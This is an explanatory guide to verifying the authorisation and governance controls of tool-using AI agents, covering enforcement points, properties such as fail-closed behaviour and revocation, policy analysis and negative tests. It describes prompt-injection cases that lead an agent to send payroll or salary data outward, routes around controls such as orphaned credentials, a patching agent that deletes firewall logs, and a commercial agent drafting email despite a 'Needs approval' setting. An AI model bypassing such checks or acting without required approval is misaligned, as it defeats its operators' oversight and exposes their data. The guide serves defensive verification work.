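# How to verify that an AI agent's authorisation and governance controls work

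## Agent controls, the properties they should have, and six kinds of check

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, such as programs that read files, query databases, send messages or move money. Organisations that deploy agents use governance controls, which are mechanisms or procedures that limit or record what an agent does, or put it under human authority. The usual controls are permissions, approval gates, revocation, logs and written policies. Verifying a control means gathering evidence on whether it does what its owner claims. The evidence needed depends on the claim. For example, aowner who claims that large payments fail without approval needs evidence of how the payment system behaves, because a policy document can establish only that approval is required.

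### How a proposed action becomes an effect

A language model on its own produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the software around the model as a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input, and a scaffold, which gives the model access to tools.

Several steps come between the model's text and any effect on the world. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. A policy component then makes the authorisation decision, which is whether this agent may perform this action with these arguments now. The enforcement point allows or blocks the call according to that decision. If the call is allowed, the tool runs and produces an effect, a change outside the agent such as a sent email or a payment. The commit point is the moment after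 which the tool can no longer undo the effect on its own. For example, a mail program can delete a message that is still in its outbox, but not one that has reached the recipient's server.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one example, the Open Agent Passport (OAP), which Uchibeke's own company develops. A hook in the agent framework halts each tool call and sends it to a policy engine. The engine compares the call with a signed "passport" that lists the agent's capabilities and limits, then allows it, denies it or escalates it to a person for approval. The specification includes escalation, but the reference implementation does not yet. No language model takes part in the decision, so an attacker who persuades the model to request a transfer must still get the request past the policy engine. The median decision took 53 milliseconds in a benchmark of 1,000 requests.

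The moment of the tool call matters because it involves the authority of several parties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the human user, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tool itself. A valid credential shows only that the agent may use the tool in general, not that the person behind the request could authorise this particular action. Systems that ignore this difference have the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary lends its own authority to someone who lacks it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example. Someone outside the privileged IT group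 asks a patching agent with broad write access to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

Governance controls apply along this whole path. Written policy, credentials and standing permissions exist before the agent starts. The authorisation decision and any approval checkpoint apply when the agent calls a tool. Logs record what happened, and revocation changes what later calls may do.

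To illustrate these parts, suppose a company lets an agent read a document folder, summarise the contents and email documents to people. Before the agent can email an attachment outside the company, a person must issue a grant that names the recipient and the file. A grant is a recorded permission that names who may do what, issued through a component the agent does not control. In this example, that component is an approval page that only employees can log in to. An employee asks the agent to send a budget file to an outside auditor and issues the grant. The model emits the call, the enforcement point in front of the mail server finds a grant with the same address and file, and the message is sent. The commit point is when the auditor's mail server accepts the message.

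Now suppose a document in the folder contains a hidden instruction to send the payroll file to an unfamiliar address. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will process. The model may well issue the tool call to send the file. The control works if the file still stays inside the company.

The company's rule can take an exact form. For every external email *e* with an attachment there must exist a grant *g* with the same recipient and the same file, such that

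issued(*g*) < commit(*e*) < ended(*g*),

where ended(*g*) is the time at which the grant expires or someone withdraws it. The approval has to precede the commit point, and it has to be alive when the commit point arrives. An approval that an employee adds an hour later, to tidy the records, does not satisfy the rule.

### Seven properties to verify

Uchibeke writes pre-action authorisation as a function, authorize(*T*, *P*, *Π*) → (*D*, *L*). It takes a tool call *T*, the agent's passport *P* and a set of policy rules *Π*, and returns a decision *D* and a signed log entry *L*. Uchibeke requires the function to have five properties: determinism, completeness, fail-closed behaviour, non-bypassability and auditability. The email rule also needs revocation and freshness, because a decision can follow correctly from inputs that are out of date.

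- Determinism: the same inputs always give the same decision.
- Completeness: every valid request receives a decision, and none falls through unanswered.
- Fail-closed behaviour: the control refuses the action when the information needed for a decision is missing or invalid. If the database of grants is down, no attachment leaves the company.
- Non-bypassability: no effect can occur without passing the enforcement point. The email agent lacks this property if it can also reach the mail server from a script.
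- Revocation: once someone withdraws a permission, no later effect can rest on it.
- Freshness: the decision does not rest on stale state, meaning facts, approvals or policy versions that were valid when recorded and no longer match the world. An employee approves the budget file on Monday, and a colleague overwrites it with salary data on Tuesday.
- Auditability: each decision and effect leaves a record from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened and on whose authority.

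Determinism here applies to the control's decision, not to the model, since identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions, as ASD's ACSC points out. Whether a decision is deterministic also depends on what counts as an input. Uchibeke argues that OAP's decisions are deterministic because the algorithm contains no sampling, external calls or time-dependent branches. Yet the paper's sample passport sets a daily spending cap and a maximum number of calls per minute. Both need a running total and a clock, so the same payment could pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon. To check determinism for such rules, a tester has to record the total and the time along with the call. Determinism doesn't make a decision correct, since a policy that permits everything is also deterministic.

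Completeness is easy to confuse with "complete mediation", an older name for non-bypassability. Complete mediation requires every request to reach the policy engine, whereas completeness covers only the requests that do reach it.

Auditability can also fail even when the decision is sound. OAP signs each decision before the tool runs but writes the log entry afterwards, in a separate step that takes about 9 milliseconds. If a crash occurs in that interval, an email could reach the auditor without being recorded in the log.

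### Prevention and detection

A prevention property requires that a forbidden effect never happens. Non-bypassability, revocation, freshness and fail-closed behaviour are prevention properties. Auditability serves detection, which means noticing a forbidden effect after it has happened.

For the email agent, the commit point separates prevention from detection. With a good log, the company learns within minutes that the payroll file went to a stranger and can then warn its staff and shut the agent down, but the stranger keeps the file. Detection is more useful when the organisation can undo the effect, such as when an agent has moved documents to the wrong folder. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* makes the general point that visibility alone does not control behaviour.

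Detection is not a dependable backup when prevention fails, because the same weakness can disable both. ASD's ACSC describes an attacker who takes over a procurement agent with excessive privileges through a minor tool. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit log looks legitimate and nobody investigates for some time.

### The reference monitor, and what "never" means

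James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, introduced the reference monitor, a preventive control that checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices against a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that implements it: it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the second condition its usual name, complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every object. They were also wary of designs that save time by remembering the results of earlier checks, because a change in authority must then reach every remembered result. ASD's ACSC warns of the same fault in agents, where an attacker can later exploit a stale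 "allow" if the system evaluates permissions only once, at startup.

OAP's policy engine is small and analysable, as Anderson's conditions require, but OAP assumes that the system always invokes the engine. Uchibeke acknowledges that the engine cannot be bypassed if the agent framework calls the hook, but that nobody can prove from the algorithm that it does, and that an adversary who controls the framework can avoid the hook. Agents may also come across a way around the controls without an adversary's help. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find orphaned credentials, left over from earlier use, and gain privileges with them.

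"No attachment leaves without a grant" is a claim about every possible run of the agent, under every prompt, document and system state. Computer scientists call this kind of claim a safety property, a term that goes back to Leslie Lamport's work in 1977. A single run in which the payroll file leaves without a grant refutes the claim. Testing could prove it only by covering every possible run, and for an agent that reads free text the number of runs has no practical limit. A flaw could therefore remain undetected even after a thousand runs in which the file stays.

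Uchibeke reports a public contest that shows how much testing can establish. Participants tried to persuade a banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under the most restrictive one. Even if those 879 attempts were independent samples of all future attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/879), or about 0.34 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a thousand attacks would produce about three breaches. The attempts were not such a sample, because participants were self-selected and tended to rely on persuasion. The strictest policy also granted the agent no capabilities, so a breach required a way around the policy engine, and persuading the model is a poor way to find one. The contest therefore gives good evidence that a persuaded model does not change the engine's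 decisions, but little evidence about whether the engine can be bypassed.

Only the structure of the system can support a claim about all runs. Suppose that only the enforcement point holds credentials for the mail server, and that network rules block every other route by which a file could leave. The claim about all runs then reduces to a few claims about credentials, network rules and the code of one component, and a verifier can examine each of them. Automated analysis may also be able to cover every possible input to the decision itself. OAP, for example, restricts its rules to comparisons of numbers and membership of finite lists, which are simple enough to analyse in this way. The conclusion holds only if the assumptions do, so trying to break the system remains useful after the analysis is finished.

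### Six kinds of check

Verifiers have six kinds of check at their disposal.

| Check | What the verifier does | Applied to the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary inspection | Reads policies, role descriptions, design documents and vendor documentation | Finds the written rule on attachments and the person responsible for it |
| Configuration inspection | Reads or analyses the settings, permissions and policy rules in force, without running the agent | Lists every account that can reach the mail server |
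| Negative test | Submits a specified forbidden input that the control must refuse | Requests an external email with a file that no grant names |
| Adversarial test | Searches for forbidden outcomes that nobody specified in advance | Plants instructions in the folder and looks for other ways out |
| Trace inspection | Checks the records of finished or running actions against a policy | Matches every attachment sent last month with a grant |
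| Human review | Judges whether a control or its evidence meets its purpose | Finds out whether employees read the files they approve |

Any test needs a test oracle, the rule that determines which outcome counts as correct. For the negative test in the table, the oracle is simply that the mail server must send nothing. Test suites usually run negative tests automatically, together with tests of permitted inputs. Without the tests of permitted inputs, a system with a broken mail connection would pass every test.

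Human review is separate from an employee's approval of an email, because the reviewer judges the whole control and the approval is part of it. Approvals need this review because, as NIST describes, agents that request permission too often condition people to click "allow" without thinking, just as some users approve a fraudulent login after repeated prompts. If that happened, the email agent's log would show a valid grant for every attachment and every negative test would pass, even though nobody had exercised any judgement.

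Older fields sort their methods in similar ways. NIST's SP 800-53A, the US government's manual for assessing security controls, has three methods: examine, interview and test. Documentary, configuration and trace inspection are all forms of examining. Negative and adversarial tests both count as testing, but the manual defines testing as comparing actual with expected behaviour under specified conditions, which fits negative tests better. Interviews contribute to human review. Systems engineers commonly list inspection, analysis, demonstration and test. Analysis belongs in its own category because reasoning from a model of the system can cover cases that no one has run, whereas a demonstration shows only that the system can do something once. Sales presentations often include a demonstration that the email agent stops at the approval page, which gives little evidence about the other routes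 to the mail server.

Auditors make a different distinction, between design and operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would achieve its aim when people and machines operate it as described. Its operation is effective if they operated it that way throughout the audit period. This distinction also works well for agents, since configuration inspection mainly provides evidence about design and trace inspection about operation. The auditors' standard of proof is less suitable. They commonly test a sample of transactions against a deviation rate they decided in advance to tolerate, which is reasonable when a deviation is an invoice with a missing signature. But a single deviation violates a prevention property, so a clean sample of last month's emails cannot establish that the property holds.

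### Three verdicts

A claim about a control can be supported, contradicted or undecidable. It is supported if the evidence favours it for the version and conditions that were checked, and contradicted if the evidence includes a case in which the claim does not hold. It is undecidable if the evidence is not enough to decide either way, which is a looser meaning than the term has in the theory of computation. For a prevention property, one confirmed breach is enough to contradict the claim for that version of the system, whereas a finding of support applies only until the next change to a tool or permission.

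Many assessment schemes have only two outcomes. SP 800-53A uses "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", and the latter includes cases in which the assessor could not obtain enough information. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, keeps them apart with the verdicts Pass, Fail and Indeterminate, and insists that missing evidence differs from a verified negative. A search for the grant behind an email may succeed and find nothing, or it may time out. If the store of grants is complete, the empty result contradicts the claim that the control worked. The timeout leaves the claim undecidable. (The email agent's records allow a finer division, into five evidence states, which belongs with audit traces.)

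Song counts an indeterminate result as a failure when a safety rule is at stake. That is a sound policy for deciding whether to release an agent, but the verifier's report should still separate the two verdicts, because an indeterminate result calls for better records and a failure calls for a better enforcement point. Some claims are undecidable however good the records are, such as whether a contractor with a company address counts as "external". These claims lie beyond the determinism boundary, the line between what a verifier can compute from records and rules and what people must first define.

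### What official guidance asked for in 2026

The joint guidance of May 2026 covers most of the seven properties. ASD's ACSC asks organisations to verify identity and authorisation for each request at runtime, through a central policy decision point. Under the guidance, agents should stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain, and should not be able to change their own privileges or write to logs. Elevated rights should end as soon as the sub-task does. High-impact actions need prior human approval, and the designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions those are. The guidance also calls for regular assessments of whether an agent can get past guardrails, monitors and human approval, but sets no pass mark. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and, until evaluation methods and standards mature, to assume that agents may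 behave unexpectedly.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly posed questions, including how to revoke an agent's keys, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to make logs tamper-proof and tie each action to a human authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, Booth and three co-authors (2026) followed with ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, deterministic access decisions, a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try, and a tamper-evident record that the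 agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide with example implementations. It still invites comments on a rolling basis through its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI).

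## Inspecting documents and configuration before the agent runs

Inspecting an organisation's documents shows which limits it has decided on, and inspecting the configuration shows whether the current settings would impose them. Both take much less effort than testing, and either can show that a claim about the controls is false. But neither shows what happens when the agent runs, so they cannot by themselves support a claim that a forbidden effect never happens.

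### What documents can establish

Four kinds of document are usually relevant to an agent's authority. A written policy sets the rule, for example that no attachment leaves the company without a grant. A delegation-of-authority table lists what each post may commit the organisation to, often up to a fixed amount. For example, a department head may approve contracts up to €10,000, and only the finance director may approve larger ones. Design documents describe where the enforcement point is and which component holds which credentials. Vendor documentation describes a product's controls and how to switch them on.

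A verifier can establish from these documents that a rule exists, who owns it and which version is in force. Testers later need this information to know what the control should refuse. Documents can also contradict one another. If the delegation table lets a department head approve up to €10,000, but a payment agent is designed to accept the same person's approval up to €25,000, at least one document is wrong, and the verifier can report this without running the agent. A table written for human staff may also not specify whether an agent working for a department head can use the head's limit, or whether three payments of €9,000 to one supplier count as a single commitment.

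Documents cannot show that the rule is enforced. The attachment policy would read the same if someone had switched off the approval page a year ago. A document may also describe an older version of the system. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats "the deployed agent is the one we documented" as a claim that needs its own evidence. It requires the run records to identify the model, the tool definitions and each control, and these must match the versions in force. Morgan (2026) proposes keeping model versions, datasets and policy settings in one versioned bundle, with owners and verification schedules for the controls. The proposal is conceptual and Morgan did not test it on a deployed system, but such a bundle would make the comparison easier.

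### Gates and advice in vendor documentation

Vendor documentation needs careful reading because it mixes controls with recommendations. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied this in software development where agents write code and submit it as pull requests (requests to merge a change into a shared codebase). They archived 121 items, 107 of them distinct documents, retrieved on 16 August 2026. The collection covered the documentation of four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), the platform controls that act on their output, and eighteen policy documents from seven providers.

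Farrag and Saber divided the work into nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the result. For each event they recorded who may act, who acts and under which identity, who has to check, who bears the consequences under the provider's terms, and what record remains. They asked separately whether the product refuses to proceed until the check takes place and whether a person performs the check. These two questions replaced a single scale of enforced, advised or absent, which did not fit one of Cursor's products.

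Fifteen of the eighteen classified mechanisms block progress. For example, GitHub prevents its agent from approving or merging its own pull request. Other passages only give advice, such as the recommendation in Claude Code's documentation to review changes before merging. Outside the tool's "auto mode", no documented control blocks the merge. The documentation mixes controls and advice without distinguishing them, and a verifier who lists the recommendation as a control will overstate what the organisation has.

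A check that blocks progress until a person acts may still involve no judgement. By default, GitHub does not run automated workflows on the agent's pull request until a user with write access clicks a button, but the user can click it without reading the pull request. In the Cursor product that did not fit the scale, an agent approves pull requests below a risk threshold that the customer sets, although Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions. An organisation with a policy of human review for every change would need to check whether anyone has turned this product on.

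The documentation often doesn't contain the answer to that kind of question. Vendors describe thirteen of the fifteen gates as ones the customer can turn on, turn off or get permission to bypass. They state the default for only six of the fifteen. Farrag and Saber inferred the other nine, mostly from instructions to enable or select the feature. Four of the fifteen operate only within a particular mode.

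The study also gives some idea of how reliable this kind of reading is. A second person, who did not know the first classification, agreed with it on 23 of 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 on whether a mechanism withholds progress and 0.75 on who performs the check, although the true values could be much lower because there were so few decisions. Claims that the documentation lacked something were less reliable. Farrag and Saber made eight, and other readers refuted five of them, four using two pages that the first reading had not cited. A verifier should therefore have a second person search the documentation before reporting that a control is undocumented.

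Keeping a dated copy of every page also makes sense because products can change. Sixteen days after the retrieval date, GitHub announced that administrators could authorise its review agent to approve pull requests. Current documentation can also be inaccurate. Some agent frameworks have documentation that implies more than the code delivers, and some memory systems work differently from how their documentation describes them.

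### Questions for a design review

In a design review, the verifier questions the plan of the system. Surapani and colleagues offer eight questions to ask before deployment, and want each one answered with evidence such as a policy file, a log excerpt or a test result:

1. Can the system itself trace every consequential action to a named person?
2. Can a reviewer read what authority a sub-agent holds, and is it narrower than its parent's?
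3. Once the agent has read untrusted content, does a write, a message or a payment have to pass an extra check?
4. Does revoking a task stop calls already under way as well as later ones?
5. Does any authorisation depend on the model being truthful about its intentions?
6. Can a non-expert who approves an important action understand what authority they are lending?
7. Can a user contest a finished action, using a record of what led to it?
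8. Could two permitted tools together disclose more than the task requires, and does anything limit that?

Design documents can answer some of these questions without a test. The email agent can read a folder that contains the payroll file and can also send email, so its tool list shows a combination that could disclose too much. For other questions, the documents can reveal a flaw but cannot rule one out. If the mail tool is designed to check a grant once and remember the answer for an hour, that contradicts a claim of immediate revocation. Even if the design checks every call, someone still has to test revocation, because the design shows only what the developers intended. According to Surapani and colleagues, questions about the model's truthfulness and about combinations of tools cannot yet be answered satisfactorily for most deployments.

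A review can also examine where the enforcement point sits, because its position determines what information it receives. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a calendar assistant reads an invitation containing an instruction to send salary data to an outside address. A guard next to the model receives the proposed email, but it cannot detect that the instruction came from the invitation unless the system tracks where content came from. A sub-agent that calls the mail tool by another route bypasses this guard. A check at the mail service would intercept that call, but it receives only a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either block all external email or let this one through. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both positions. A reviewer can usually tell from an architecture diagram whether a system is meant to have them.

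### From declared to effective permission

The verifier first lists the agent's identities (accounts, roles and tokens), its tools, the scopes that limit each token, and the policy rules. This list shows the declared permissions, from which the verifier then has to work out the effective permissions, meaning everything the agent can bring about under the combined settings.

The two differ because the relevant settings are in several places. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, one of the configurations that Surapani and colleagues analyse, the agent runs under a role in IAM, the identity and access management system of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The role's policy sets which models, stored files and knowledge bases the agent may use, but each function the agent can call has its own policy allowing the role to call it, so reading only one of these policies gives an incomplete answer. The functions also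 run under their own roles, so an agent with few permissions may still reach a database through a function that has many. When one agent calls another, it uses its own role's permissions, which are not limited to what the user delegated for the task.

If the inventory is complete, an upper bound on the effective permissions of an agent *a* is

Eff(*a*) = ⋃ (Allow(*i*) ∖ Deny(*i*)), over all identities *i* in Reach(*a*).

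Reach(*a*) contains the identities of agent *a* and of every tool it can call, directly or through other tools. Allow(*i*) is the set of actions that the rules permit for identity *i*, and Deny(*i*) is the set that some rule forbids. The agent can take at most the actions that are in Allow(*i*) but not in Deny(*i*) for at least one identity in Reach(*a*). This is an upper bound because a tool may not use all its rights. For example, if a function has full access to a database but can run only one fixed query, the agent can run only that query through it. The verifier can lower the bound by reading the function's code. The bound fails if the inventory of identities is incomplete, for example because it omits a forgotten credential in a folder that the agent can read.

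The next step is to compare Eff(*a*) with Need(*t*), the set of actions that task *t* requires. The excess is Eff(*a*) ∖ Need(*t*). Suppose the email agent's manifest, the list of tools it may call, contains a folder reader, a summariser and a mail tool. The folder reader runs under a company account that can also create public links to files. If the reader passes arbitrary commands to the file service, the agent can share the payroll file outside the company through a link without sending an email, a route that the manifest alone would not reveal.

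Zhao discusses a similar agent, whose manifest doesn't limit the recipient's domain even though the task involves only one outside lawyer. A reader can tell from the configuration that the agent is allowed to email any domain, but not whether a person approved every email it sent in March, because a configuration contains no record of emails.

The verifier also has to check for drift, meaning differences between the settings that reviewers approved and those now in force. An administrator may have edited a rule, or the operator of a tool server may have added tools. Some agents can change their own configuration by installing plugins or registering new servers, and Surapani and colleagues point out that the approved identity then no longer describes the running agent. One remedy they discuss is to tie the agent's credentials to a digest, a short fingerprint, of its system prompt, model, tool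 list and memory, so that any change would invalidate the credentials and force a new authorisation. But prompts and memory contain ordinary language, and a trivial edit changes a simple digest as much as a dangerous one does.

Configuration can drift even when nobody at the organisation changes a setting, because unset options follow the vendor's defaults. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, blocks merges of pull requests that no person has approved. According to the documentation that Farrag and Saber collected, it is the starting mode on some subscription plans from version 2.1.228 onwards, but is off for enterprise accounts and for runs without a user interface. Two developers with identical settings files could therefore have different controls, so the inventory should also record the product version and plan.

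### Analysing every request a policy allows

A person can understand five rules by reading them, but not five hundred that interact. An automated policy analyser translates the rules into logic and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The solver's answer covers every request that the model of the policy can express, not only those that somebody thought to test. In 2018 John Backes and colleagues at Amazon described one such analyser, Zelkova, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. AWS uses it to find resources that outsiders can reach. Amazon later designed a policy language, Cedar, that leaves out features such as loops so that a solver can reason about policies exactly.

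A small policy for the email agent shows what such an analysis can find. It has two rules, and the system refuses everything they do not permit:

- Rule 1: permit an email if the recipient's address ends in "company.example".
- Rule 2: permit an email if a current grant names its recipient and its attachment.

The verifier asks the solver for a request *r* that breaks the company's requirement of a grant for external attachments:

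allowed(*r*) ∧ attachment(*r*) ∧ domain(*r*) ≠ "company.example" ∧ ¬grant(*r*),

where domain(*r*) is the text after the last @ in the address. The solver finds one: an email with the payroll file to stranger@notcompany.example. The address ends in the right letters, but the domain belongs to someone else. A tester who tried an internal address, an approved outside address and an unapproved one at another company would probably have seen three correct results and missed the fault.

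The fix is to require the ending "@company.example". The solver can then prove that no request satisfies the formula, because every address that Rule 1 accepts has the company's domain and every email that Rule 2 accepts has a grant.

Analysis can also find contradictions. Suppose the security team adds a third rule that forbids all email to outside recipients. In both IAM and Cedar, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it, so Rule 2 can no longer let an external email through. An analysis that checked only the security requirement would report success, because the requirement still holds. A second query for any external email that the policy allows would return nothing, revealing that employees are issuing grants for emails that the system always refuses.

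The proof holds for the model, and the real mail tool may behave differently. If the tool accepts several recipients in one field, the text "stranger@elsewhere.example,anna@company.example" satisfies the repaired rule, and the stranger receives the file. The proof assumes that grant(*r*) is true only when a person has issued a grant. It does not cover traffic that never reaches the policy engine. With complex policies, a solver may run out of time and leave the claim undecided.

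Research on agent permissions has focused more on policies than on their enforcement. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions for their agents. Eleven ground their policies in formal methods, but none comes with a proof that the enforcement code carries out the policy. Michael and Roesner argue that such a proof would be worth the effort because the enforcement code is a small part of any agent.

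### Judging whether a permission is excessive

A solver can work out what a policy allows, but someone still has to decide what the task needs. Automatic scanners try to estimate this from the configuration. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that audit agents, measures how well they do. One of its boards gives the method only the configuration and the agent's stated task or role. This board has 1,187 configurations from six sources, which together declare 6,734 capabilities. The method has to flag the 43 per cent of capabilities labelled "excess" and no others.

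The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged capabilities that are excess) and recall (the share of excess capabilities that the method flags). A method that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.43, so its F1 is 2 × 0.43 / (1 + 0.43), or about 0.601. A useful scanner has to beat that score. A combination of five keyword rules scored 0.654 and found 91 per cent of the excess capabilities. Its F1 and recall imply a precision of about 0.51, so nearly half of its warnings were false.

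The pooled score hides large differences between the sources. The crewai, n8n and mcp cases come from public agent definitions, workflow templates and tool servers respectively. The sweagent cases are coding agents with recorded runs, the injecagent cases come from a set of prompt-injection tests, and the benchmark's authors wrote the synthetic cases.

| Source | Configurations | Why a capability counts as excess | F1, flag everything | F1, rule set |
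|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | 219 | Two language models agree that the task does not need it | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| crewai | 298 | Two language models agree that the task does not need it | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| sweagent | 130 | The agent did not use it in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| mcp | 144 | Two language models agree that the task does not need it | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| synthetic | 56 | The benchmark's authors added it to a minimal set | 0.763 | 0.842 |
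| injecagent | 340 | It is an attacker's tool in the test case | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| All | 1,187 | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 |

The labels account for much of this range. In every injecagent configuration, the tool that the user needs comes first and the attacker's tools follow, so a rule that keeps the first entry and flags the rest scores a perfect 1.000 without reading any names or permissions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that results on injecagent and the synthetic cases measure how people built the data. A high score on either is poor evidence that a scanner would recognise an excessive permission in a real company.

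The sweagent labels have a different weakness, since a tool that goes unused in one run may still be necessary. A tool for undoing a failed change would count as excess in every run that went well. On n8n, crewai and mcp, the labels record what two language models agreed on. Their agreement was moderately good overall (kappa 0.67) but lowest on crewai and n8n, the two sources whose results Zhao and colleagues consider most informative about the methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest having people label a sample to show whether the scanners' advantage on those two sources is real or an effect of noisy labels. A third language model that took no part in the labelling scored 0.695 overall, which could reflect better judgement or merely preferences it shares with the other two.

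A verifier can use such a scanner to produce a list of possible problems for a person to check. An empty list is little evidence that a configuration has no problems. One of the five rules, which looks for privilege escalation, was right about four times in five when it flagged something, but its scores imply that it found only about one in a hundred of the excess capabilities. Before relying on a scanner, an organisation should label some of its own configurations by hand and test whether the scanner does better on them than simply flagging everything.

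### When an agent does not follow its settings

Even a correct setting may not control what the product does. Michael and Roesner compared settings with behaviour in five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a dedicated account. Where the product allowed it, they granted a few permissions, such as access to a Gmail account or a local folder, and gave the agent tasks that needed them. They repeated the tasks in a fresh session under each available setting, then withdrew the permissions and tried the tasks again.

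The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". In the browser's log, the tool call had a field marking approval as not required. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic, Claude's developer, on 2 July. They infer that a language model sometimes reviews the action instead of the user. When they asked Claude, it said it had inferred permission from the prompt, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Users could not switch off this behaviour without giving up the tool.

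The agent created a draft but did not send it, so it had not reached the commit point. The result still contradicts the claim that "Needs approval" always makes the agent ask. Inspecting the configuration would not have revealed the problem, because the setting was correct.

The other products had different gaps. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without approval, although chat mode required approval for every such action. Codex had a visible switch for automatic review by a language model, but it was off by default and applied to all tools in a session at once. Claude Cowork gave users no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones still had it when reopened. All five products are closed-source and change often, so an organisation that relies on one of these settings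 would have to repeat the exercise on the version it uses, and again after updates.

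## Automated tests and negative tests of authorisation decisions

An automated test suite can save the work of repeating such checks by hand after every update. The suite submits prepared requests to the running system and compares each outcome with the expected one. For authorisation, the most useful requests are usually those the control must refuse. How much evidence a pass gives that the control works depends on whether a program or a language model makes the decision, and on who chose the requests.

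### From a rule to test cases

A good set of negative tests violates each condition of the exact rule in turn while satisfying the rest. The email rule has three conditions: the grant names the recipient, names the file and is still valid at the commit point. If the recipient and the file are both wrong, a refusal doesn't show which of them the control checked.

Tests of time or amount limits also need values just inside the limit and exactly on it, because programmers easily confuse "before" with "no later than". Tests with missing and unreadable inputs show whether the control fails closed. Positive tests show whether permitted requests still go through.

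Six cases for the email agent could look like this. The enforcement point recognises two statuses for a grant, "active" and "ended".

| Case | Request and state of the grants | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Positive | Budget file to the auditor, arriving at 16:59:59. An active grant names both and ends at 17:00:00 | Exactly one email arrives, at the right address and with the right file |
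| 2. Negative, no grant | Payroll file to a stranger. No grant names either | Nothing arrives. Reason: no grant |
| 3. Negative, wrong file | Payroll file to the auditor. An active grant names the auditor and the budget file | Nothing arrives. Reason: grant does not cover this file |
| 4. Boundary, expired | As in case 1, but arriving at 17:00:00 | Nothing arrives. Reason: grant has ended |
| 5. Missing input | As in case 1, but the database of grants is offline | Nothing arrives. Error: grants unavailable |
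| 6. Unreadable input | As in case 1, but the grant's status is "approved" | Nothing arrives. Error: unknown status |

The last column gives the expected outcome (the test oracle), but the tester still has to decide where to observe the actual outcome. The agent's own reply is unreliable, because a model can report an email as sent or blocked when it was not. The enforcement point's log shows the decision but not the effect. The tester can observe the effect directly by using a mail server they control in place of external ones. Confirming that nothing arrived is harder, because a message may still be queued for another attempt, so the test has to run until the queue is empty.

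The expiry cases need a clock the tester can set. If the enforcement point checks the grant at 16:59:59 and the server accepts the email two seconds later, the decision was correct when the control made it, but the email still broke the rule.

The reason for a refusal matters too. Uchibeke's policy engine attaches a code to every decision. In the banking contest, 173 of the 2,419 denials carried a code for requests that the engine could not evaluate, for example because a field was missing. If a tester checking a payment limit forgets to include the currency, the engine denies the request, and a tester who ignores the code will conclude that the limit works. The published algorithm has seven exits (five denials, one escalation and one approval), and a tester can write at least one case for each. None of these exits has the code for requests that can't be evaluated, so cases derived only from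 the algorithm would miss it.

The same paper's sample refund policy shows why boundary cases are worth testing. It denies a refund if the amount is greater than the limit, so a refund of exactly the limit should pass and the next larger amount should fail. A refund of −100 would also satisfy the rule as printed, because the required format specifies only that the amount is a number. Another component may reject negative refunds, and a test would show whether one does.

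### Why a different result is not enough

*Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026) sets out a disciplined approach to such cases. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted, and parts of it, including the full threat model, are unwritten. It concerns programs that verify records of what agents did, but its approach to testing also suits enforcement points.

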